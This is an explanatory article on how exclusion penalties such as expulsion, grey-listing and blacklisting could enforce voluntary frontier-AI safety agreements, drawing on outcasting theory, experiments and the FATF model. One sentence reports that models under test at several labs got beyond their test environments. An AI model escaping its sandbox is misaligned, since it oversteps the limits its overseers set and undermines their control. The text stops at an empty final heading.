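# Expulsion and blacklisting as ways to enforce voluntary AI agreements

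## How exclusion is meant to enforce an agreement

A group can penalize a party that breaks its rules by expelling or blacklisting it. Expulsion ends the offender's membership. Blacklisting publicly names the offender and calls on others to restrict their dealings with it. Both are forms of exclusion, meaning penalties that deny a party membership or its benefits, and neither depends on a court or a police force. Governments, sports bodies and trade associations have used exclusion against money laundering, doping, the trade in conflict diamonds and unsafe industrial practice.

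AI companies and governments have signed a growing number of voluntary agreements on the safety of the most capable models. No court or regulator enforces these agreements, and most include no penalty for a member that breaks them. Whether exclusion could serve as a penalty depends on what a member would lose by it and how likely that loss is.

### Why members break rules they want

Suppose three frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, agree to test every new model for two months before releasing it. All three would rather everyone tested than nobody did. But each does better still if it releases immediately while the other two test, because it gains two months of sales and keeps most of the safety that its rivals' testing provides. If its rivals are cheating, a company that tests alone loses sales during the delay and gets little safety in return.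 Each company therefore gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, a problem economists call free-riding, and the three can end up without the rule even though they all sincerely want it.

The injured side in a commercial contract can sue. Members of a compact cannot, so they can only threaten to end their future relationship. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes a bargain in which no third party rules on violations or sets damages, so the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement. This is simple between two parties, but in a larger group it would also punish everyone who had kept to the agreement. Exclusion is meant to direct the loss at the offender instead.

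### Suspension, expulsion and the two kinds of list

Suspension takes away a member's rights for a time, on stated conditions for return, as when a library stops lending to a reader until the reader pays the fines. Expulsion ends membership with no fixed date of return, as when a chess club removes a player for cheating. Grey-listing means publicly naming a party as deficient while it works on an agreed plan to correct the fault, much as a hygiene inspector posts a poor grade in a restaurant's window and comes back to check the repairs. Blacklisting means publicly naming a party and calling on others to restrict dealings with it. For example, a town's pubs may circulate a violent drinker's photograph and ask one another not to serve him.

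Suspension and expulsion withhold things the group supplies, such as votes, access to meetings or shared information. A blacklist works mainly through outsiders, such as banks, customers or insurers, who read it and change how they treat the named party. A group with little to withhold can therefore still do harm with a blacklist, and a blacklist can also affect a party that never joined. However, its effect depends on outsiders the group does not control.

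### Outcasting

In *Outcasting*, Yale Law School professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro (2011) named this kind of enforcement and gave a general theory of it. They define outcasting as "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They were answering an old complaint that international law is not really law because no police enforce it. They replied that enforcement need not involve violence, and that the body that makes the rules need not be the one that enforces them.

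The medieval Church had two degrees of exclusion. Under minor excommunication, the clergy refused the offender the sacraments. Under major excommunication, the laity also had to stop associating with him. Hathaway and Shapiro call the clergy's refusal internal outcasting, because the institution's own officials carry it out, and the laity's shunning external outcasting. Modern treaties use both. The World Health Organization's assembly can suspend the voting privileges of a state that does not pay its contributions, which is internal outcasting. The World Trade Organization uses external outcasting when it authorises an injured state to withdraw trade concessions, up to a fixed amount, from a state that refuses to comply with a ruling.

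Some agreements produce a benefit that nobody can withhold. If one country tortures its citizens, its treaty partners cannot sensibly respond by torturing their own, and a country that breaks an ozone treaty still shares the ozone layer with everyone else. Hathaway and Shapiro show how treaty drafters have dealt with this by attaching a private benefit to the public one. The European human rights convention is part of the Council of Europe, which can expel a member and so end its access to many political and economic programmes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy ozone, lets its parties trade the controlled substances with one another but not with outsiders, and a party that breaks the rules can lose the right to trade. An AI safety compact has the same problem because a lower risk of catastrophe protects members and non-members alike. Expulsion therefore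 penalises an offender only if the compact also gives its members something that outsiders do not get.

Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting can fail. Burma under its military government had so few ties left that other states had little more to withdraw. Rules against dumping oil at sea were long hard to enforce because inspectors could seldom trace a slick to a ship. Powerful members are also hard to punish. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year, but by 2011 it had not done so. The United States supplied 58 percent of Antigua's imports. Overuse can also weaken exclusion, because outcasts are less isolated when there are many of them. One French provincial assembly complained that the Church had excommunicated most of the population.

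All the modern examples rest on treaties, whose parties have accepted legal duties and usually some procedure for judging a breach. Members of a voluntary compact can also use exclusion, but they have to write the procedure themselves.

### The member's calculation

In Telser's account a party weighs the gain from violating the agreement against the future benefits it would lose if the others found out. For a member facing exclusion, a simple version of that comparison is:

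comply if G ≤ p × V × T

G is the gain from the breach, and p is the chance that the group both detects and punishes it. V is how much more membership is worth each year than the outside option, which is the best the party can do once it is excluded, including joining or founding a rival group. T is the number of years the exclusion lasts.

In a hypothetical example, a breach is worth 3, membership is worth 1 a year more than the outside option, and exclusion lasts 4 years. If the chance of detection and punishment is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2, which is less than 3, so the member breaches. The member complies once the chance exceeds 0.75. At 0.8, for example, the expected loss is 3.2.

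That figure is hard to reach because p is the chance of detecting a breach multiplied by the chance that the group then acts on it. If inspectors catch nine breaches in ten and the group acts on eight in ten of those, p is 0.72. The expected loss is then 2.88, and the member still breaches. The outside option matters just as much. If a rival group offers an expelled member half of what it lost, V drops to 0.5, and the loss is only 2 even when punishment is certain.

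Longer exclusion adds less to the threat than the formula suggests, because the formula counts a benefit four years away as fully as one today, which few companies would do. If a member values each year's benefits at four-fifths of the year before, permanent expulsion weighs no more than the loss of five years of membership at full value (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). With a 0.5 chance of expulsion, the expected loss is 2.5, which is still too little. In theory, length should make no difference at all if members must pay to vote for exclusion. Kittel and Neuhofer's *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game* starts from the prediction that members will not pay, so nobody need fear exclusion. In the formula, p is then zero, and so is the expected loss, whatever the value of T.

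The formula also treats G and V as independent, but in a technological race they may not be. A developer that breaks a compact to get ahead could gain a lead so large that it no longer needs what the other members offer, in which case the breach would both increase the gain and reduce the penalty.

### Small penalties first

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, spent decades studying how villagers and fishers share forests, pastures, fishing grounds and irrigation water. She found that durable arrangements often punish first offences lightly, whereas the calculation, taken at face value, implies punishing them heavily. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) describes graduated sanctions as one of eight features common to systems that had lasted. These are penalties that start low and increase depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. The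 first penalty was often too small to change whether breaking the rule was worthwhile. This puzzled Ostrom because she had previously studied policing, where the literature held that a penalty had to outweigh the gain.

Ostrom explains that the first penalty works by giving people information. Most users will keep to a rule as long as they believe that others do. From a token fine, the offender learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that cheating gets noticed. A small fine also leaves room for honest mistakes. In the hills of Nepal, Ostrom saw a cow penned in the middle of a village because its owner had ignored a verbal warning about the irrigation rules. The cow stayed there, and the village council got its milk, until the farmer paid a modest fee. Every neighbour knew whose cow it was. In the formula, a small early penalty barely changes the loss but raises the offender's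 estimate of p.

The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker than their reputation suggests. Ostrom reports that 24 of 33 studies testing her eight principles were moderately or highly supportive, but that result covers the principles as a set. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, examined the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some of them covering several centuries. They found graduated sanctions to be rare, with a ratio of 0.07 in the Dutch records, 0.01 in the Spanish and none in the English. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no formal sanction. De Moor and colleagues suggest that commoners who made their own rules felt more bound by them and needed less punishment. However, archives preserve only formal penalties, so they would not record verbal warnings like those used in Nepal. Laboratory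 evidence is more supportive. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, found graduated penalties more effective than strict ones in the long term.

A compact has reason to include suspension and grey-listing as well as expulsion, because a group that can only expel members must either overreact to a first offence or ignore it.

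### An experiment with expulsion

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), three economists at Brown University, tested the threat of expulsion directly in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*. They put students in groups of sixteen and gave each student 10 experimental dollars in each of fifteen periods. Students could keep the money or put any part of it into a common account. Each dollar in the account paid 20 cents to every member of the group, whether or not they had contributed, so a contributed dollar produced $3.20 for the group but returned only 20 cents to the contributor.

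The baseline version had no expulsion vote. In the expulsion version, players saw what everyone had contributed and then voted on whom to remove. If half or more of the current members voted against a player, that player spent the remaining periods in a second group, where members had 5 dollars a period instead of 10 and could not vote. Each person who had voted for a successful expulsion paid a small charge. The economists ran eight sessions with a total of 128 students. In half of the sessions, students played the baseline game and then the expulsion game, and in the other half they played the expulsion game twice.

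| Version | Contributions in period 1 | Contributions later | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no expulsion | 67% | 31% in period 3, 8% in period 15 | none |
| Expulsion, after a baseline game | 83% | about 98% in period 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first of two games | 87% | 90–94% up to period 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second of two games | 95% | 100% in periods 10 to 13 | 1.25 |

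The percentages for the expulsion games cover only the players still in the original group. Average earnings in these games were higher than in the baseline, even with the expelled players' low earnings included.

Contributions rose mostly because of the threat of expulsion. Players gave more from the first period, before anyone had voted. Those who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, usually gave more in the next period, so a failed vote served as a warning, much as the cow did in Nepal. But contributions fell sharply in the last period, which had no vote after it. Cinyabuguma and colleagues call this the dark side of the mechanism, because players had cooperated out of fear of expulsion and had not learned to trust one another. The formula gives the same result, since T is zero when no future periods remain to lose. A compact that members expect to lapse, or to matter less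 in a few years, would have the same weakness.

The rules of the game also made expulsion an unusually strong threat. If all sixteen players contributed everything, each earned 32 dollars a period, while a lone cheat earned 40, a gain of 8. An expelled player earned about 5, a loss of roughly 27, because most players in the second group soon stopped contributing. A one-in-three chance of losing membership for a single period is therefore enough to deter cheating. Cheating was also always detected, because every contribution appeared on every screen. The result is good evidence that expulsion can sustain cooperation when membership is valuable, cheating is visible and expelled members do badly, but it doesn't show how often real agreements meet those conditions.

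Groups may at least be willing to adopt such a rule. In a later experiment, Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger let players vote on whether to have an exclusion rule (*Voting on the Threat of Exclusion in a Public Goods Experiment*). A significant share of groups chose one even when it cost them money, and support grew as play went on.

### Four questions for any agreement

How far a real agreement departs from the laboratory comes down to four questions.

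- What is membership worth? The answer has to count only what an outsider cannot get, which for a safety agreement leaves out the safety itself.
- Who detects breaches? Members may report on themselves or on one another, or they may let in an outside inspector. Where nobody can see a breach, p is close to zero and the size of the penalty is irrelevant.
- Who decides? Some groups act by majority, while others follow a consensus rule, under which any single member, often including the accused, can block a sanction. Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in the *International Journal of the Commons*, compared sanctions that individuals impose alone with sanctions that need collective agreement, and found the collective kind hard to use because consensus was difficult to reach. The deciders also have their own interests to consider, since expelling a member can cost the group as well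 as the offender.
- Where can an excluded party go? It may carry on alone at little cost, find customers who do not care about the list, or start a rival group with other outcasts.

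## What AI agreements can take away from a member

AI companies have signed four main agreements on the safety of frontier models since 2023, and the British government wants states to sign a fifth. None of the four includes a procedure for expelling a company that breaks its promises. Only the European Union's code of practice is backed by penalties, and those come from a law that binds companies whether or not they sign the code.

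| Agreement | Who signed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; sixteen by mid-2024 | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East; four more later | Nobody |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | More than two dozen companies; xAI signed one chapter of three and Meta refused | The European Commission's AI Office |
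| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An outside auditor that each company hires |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Nobody yet | "Independent experts", not yet named |

### The early pledges and how well companies kept them

The 2023 signatories made eight promises to the Biden administration, including to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also agreed to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the administration appointed nobody to check whether the signatories kept them.

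Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero may sometimes reflect secrecy, since companies have reasons not to describe their defences in public. But no group could punish a member for breaking a promise that outsiders cannot check.

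The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that named the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos graded those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. These low scores do not prove that any company broke a promise, because the companies had never agreed to the criteria. The signatories that published nothing are a clearer case, because they missed the deadline they had agreed to.

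Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 but published its account of the safety testing only some weeks later. *TIME* reported that August that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. No body had the authority to settle the dispute, so there was no finding and no penalty. Although outsiders had spotted the alleged breach, there was no chance of punishment, so p in the earlier formula was still zero.

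### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU code works differently because it is a guide to complying with a law. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU to document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, give practical steps for meeting those duties.

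A company that signs and follows the code gets a recognised way to show that it is obeying the Act. The European Commission, which enforces these parts of the Act, offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta therefore had to show in other ways that it met each of its duties under the Act, and xAI had to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission also warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. For companies this large, that mostly meant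 more work for lawyers, and both could still sell in Europe.

The Act's strongest powers apply equally to signatories and non-signatories. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from any supplier of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model. It can order the supplier to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the supplier up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

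A company expelled from the code would therefore lose about as much as Meta did by refusing to sign, which is not much. The deterrent is binding law, which still applies to a company after it leaves the code. This gives the arrangement one clear advantage over the American pledges.

### Embedded evaluators and a slower race

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. They spoke after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay with a plan for the slowdown, the Associated Press reported (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

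Amodei's first proposal was embedded evaluators, outside assessors with "ongoing, employee-like access" to a frontier developer. They would monitor safety practices from inside, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

This makes breaches much easier to detect than under the 2023 and Seoul pledges. An assessor who only tests a finished model learns little about whether the company skipped a step while training it, and an evaluator based at the company has a much better chance of finding out. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Huamani and Chan that independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish what they are committing to.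 Evaluators can report a breach only if the rule has been written down, and a company that admits them by choice can also ask them to leave.

The rest of the plan concerned the pace of development. Amodei hoped the leading companies could agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. He wanted Washington to give the companies a waiver from antitrust law so that they could do so. He also ranked the agreements that governments might reach with one another, starting with the most feasible:

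- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattack, possibly through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves
- "full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development

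The gain from cheating rises along the same list. A developer gives up almost nothing by refusing to help with biological weapons, so a weak penalty may be enough to enforce that rule. Under a speed limit on self-improvement, it would give up what it is racing for. Amodei argued that this sacrifice is small, because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". That is plausible if everyone slows together, but less plausible for a single cheat whose systems would keep improving themselves while its rivals held back.

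Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought a slowdown was possible in theory but called the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit their access to electricity, water and other resources that data centres need. Losing its electricity or chip supply would hurt a developer far more than losing a seat at a meeting, but a group of companies can't cut off either by itself.

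Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the plan on different grounds. He wrote that a few powerful labs in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Huamani and Chan also quote his view that a "small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such a consequential technology under the cover of an antitrust waiver. Gomez runs a smaller competitor and so has a commercial interest in the question, but his company had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul pledges, so he seems unlikely to oppose safety commitments in general. His objection is stronger against an agreement that can expel members, because companies that both write the rules and judge breaches could use a breach as a pretext to expel a rival.

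### The White House Accord

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, the companies had a new agreement that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had drafted. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traced its origin to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. Huang helped gather support. Two people told Politico that administration officials also contributed to the text.

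President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, that day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so later White House statements list SpaceX instead. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch.

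The text fills one page and carries a second title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised what they called "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
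2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the wording about hacking. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test got beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

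*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding," compared it to a constitution, and promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth. "Morally binding" accurately describes the enforcement. Stan found no penalties or timeline in the text, so the only sanction for a breach was disapproval. However, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised an audit it never had might still face a lawsuit.

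Opinions differed on how much the companies had given up. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation, judged the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

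Avani Desai runs Schellman, an auditing firm that sells AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observed that the companies had agreed to independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and another could set a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Both would have kept the promise as written, so the other signatories would have no grounds for expelling them.

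The other signatories might not find out about a breach. Under the four steps, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the audited company's own board, and the companies did not promise to show them to one another or to the government. To punish breaches, a compact would need to require that at least a summary of each audit go to the people who decide on the penalty.

Trump said at the signing that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members included Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.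 Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) did not identify the task force as the promised overseer or committee, and Trump described a much wider job for it, starting with keeping the United States ahead in AI. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

In practice, the task force has taken responsibility for the accord. On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committee is weaker.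 Each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January to review the company's compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make the accord easier to enforce than it was in September, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day. They do less to ensure the quality of the audits, since the companies write their own minimum standards and, as Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges also remain voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces only public embarrassment and perhaps an uncomfortable meeting. The task force would be reluctant to punish companies, because its first duty is to keep America in the lead and every company it might punish contributes to that lead.

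### A compact between governments

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety called the "Manchester Compact". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to use it to get the compact agreed. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

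Burnham offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion. Burnham did not name any signatories or penalties.

If the compact becomes a G20 agreement, its members will have to make decisions by consensus, as the G20 does. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden said it should be removed from the G20, but other members, including China, opposed this and Russia stayed. A host has more freedom than the group. In November 2025, Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami. Such an exclusion lasts only as long as the host's G20 presidency and depends on one government's wishes, so it is a poor model for punishing breaches of a safety rule.

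### What a member would lose

If the White House Accord's signatories agreed that they could expel one another, whether any of them feared expulsion would depend on V in the formula, the yearly value of membership compared with being outside.

Microsoft and Amazon give some idea of how companies fare outside the accord. Their leaders attended the same lunch as the signatories, and neither company has to meet the December deadlines. A company expelled for a breach would be worse off than one that never joined, because the public would learn that it had broken the agreement. The other things it might lose fall under five headings.

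**Reputation** is the only thing a member would automatically lose if expelled from the accord, and the loss would probably be modest. The accord followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and investors had hardly reacted to those failures. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in the same week that *The New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Business customers may be harder to reassure. Desai argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it and what the assessment left out. If large customers or their insurers began to require membership, expulsion would work like a blacklist and could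 cost a company sales.

**Shared threat information.** The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Unlike safety itself, this information is something a group can withhold from an expelled member. The loss would be moderate, and smaller for the largest developers, which see many attacks on their own systems. Withholding it would also put the public at risk, for example if the Forum stopped warning an expelled company about a new way of tricking models into helping with weapons. The Forum is also separate from the accord, so a company expelled from one could remain in the other.

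**Regulatory goodwill.** In Europe, regulatory goodwill spares a company the paperwork that Meta took on by refusing the code. It is worth less in the United States for now, because an administration that opposes new AI rules has little leniency to offer. It would be worth much more there if Congress wrote the four steps into law and a regulator had to decide which companies to inspect first.

**Government contracts.** In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is a small sum for a company raising $30 billion, although a government customer also brings prestige and further work. The signatories did not make contracts depend on keeping the accord. The government could easily do so, since the Pentagon's chief technology officer sits on the task force, and it could turn this benefit into a penalty more quickly than the other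 four.

**A voice in the rules.** The signatories' regular meetings are meant to produce standards that may one day become law. An expelled company would then have to obey rules written by its competitors, which is what Gomez complained of from outside. This could be the largest of the five losses, but it is also the least certain, because the meetings may produce nothing binding. A big company also has other ways to be heard. Zuckerberg shaped the whole accord after talking with the Speaker of the House at dinner, and expulsion would not have ended that kind of access.

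## Financial Action Task Force grey-listing

Like the White House Accord, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has little of its own to withdraw as punishment. It lends no money and runs no courts. But when it names a country as weak on money laundering, foreign banks and investors pull back, and most named countries later change their laws. Some proposals for governing AI use the FATF as a model.

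The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other states. Its members agree on standards, known as the 40 Recommendations, for preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The standards are not binding under any treaty. FATF has 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend the standards to most other countries and territories.

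### How a country gets onto the list and off it

The process usually starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries assess how well a country prevents financial crime. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), describes the steps. A team of about five, with at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement, studies the country's rules and then visits for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting and settle its wording. The report grades the country on each of the 40 Recommendations and on eleven measures of how well its system works in practice.

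Poor grades lead to a review. The thresholds in FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* include failing grades on 20 or more Recommendations, or the lowest grade on six or more of the eleven practical measures. A member can also nominate a country because of a specific threat, and a country that stays out of the regional bodies or holds back its results faces review too. What follows has six steps:

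1. The country gets a year to fix its faults before any public naming.
2. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of experts draws up an action plan with it, and its government promises at a high political level to carry out the plan by set dates.
3. FATF publishes the country's name at the end of a plenary. It holds these in February, June and October.
4. The country reports regularly to the regional group, which meets three times a year.
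5. Once the country has completed all or nearly all of the plan, experts visit to check that the reforms are under way and likely to last.
6. If the visit goes well, FATF removes the country at its next plenary.

The FATF process is a public version of the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in villages, with a private warning before the first penalty. It also detects violations better than most agreements do, because evaluators visit each country in turn, whether or not anyone suspects it of breaking the rules.

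Every decision to list or remove a country requires consensus among FATF's members (FATF, 2025), but in practice FATF has not given each member a veto. When the United States and its allies moved to grey-list Pakistan in February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected. China and Saudi Arabia then dropped their objections, and Turkey could not stop the listing alone.

### The grey list and the blacklist

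FATF keeps two lists, commonly called the grey list and the blacklist. The grey list, officially "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", is for countries that have agreed to a plan to fix their faults and are working on it. The blacklist, officially "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", is for countries that have serious faults and have done too little to fix them.

| | Grey list | Blacklist |
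|---|---|---|
| What FATF asks of other countries | To consider its findings when they assess risk | Extra checks on customers and transactions and, in the worst cases, countermeasures |
| Membership after the October 2026 plenary | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea |

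The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, leaving 18. It also warned Vietnam that it would consider "next steps" if reform did not speed up before the next plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

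FATF asks governments to close the branches of North Korean banks and end correspondent relationships with them, the accounts through which banks in different countries move money for one another. For Myanmar, it asks only for extra checks, which it says should not hold up aid or the money that migrants send home.

Most countries leave the grey list within a few years. Of the nineteen on it in February 2021, sixteen were off both lists by the end of October 2026, Myanmar had moved to the blacklist, and only Syria and Yemen were still grey-listed. FATF had accepted by 2014 that both had largely completed their plans on paper, but war then prevented the inspection visit required for removal.

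### Banks and investors impose the cost

Many banks reduce their business with grey-listed countries, a practice bankers call de-risking, even though FATF asks nobody to punish those countries. FATF does not call for extra checks on their customers, and it tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that large banks keep automated ratings of country risk and typically update them when FATF publishes its lists. A worse rating can mean more paperwork for each payment, lower credit limits or the end of a correspondent relationship. If a small bank in a listed country brings in less revenue than the extra checks cost, dropping it is the cheapest way to comply.

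The political scientist Julia Morse calls the whole effect market enforcement. It is a form of what Hathaway and Shapiro called external outcasting, except that private firms do the shunning to protect their own business.

National governments limit how freely banks can choose their response to grey-listing. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to consider FATF's stance when reviewing their policies. The European Union goes further by requiring banks, lawyers and accountants to apply extra checks to every country on its own high-risk list, which takes FATF's list into account, according to The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026). Britain used to require extra checks on grey-listed countries too.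 Since 30 June 2026 its law has automatically required them only for blacklisted countries, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains, though British banks must still apply them wherever they judge the risk to be high.

Governments had already made banks liable for money laundering, so FATF did not have to persuade banks to care about it. A bank that ignores FATF's lists can get into trouble with its own regulator. The customers of an AI company have no comparable duty to check whether their supplier is in good standing, so they would pay much less attention to an AI blacklist, at least at first.

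### How much grey-listing costs

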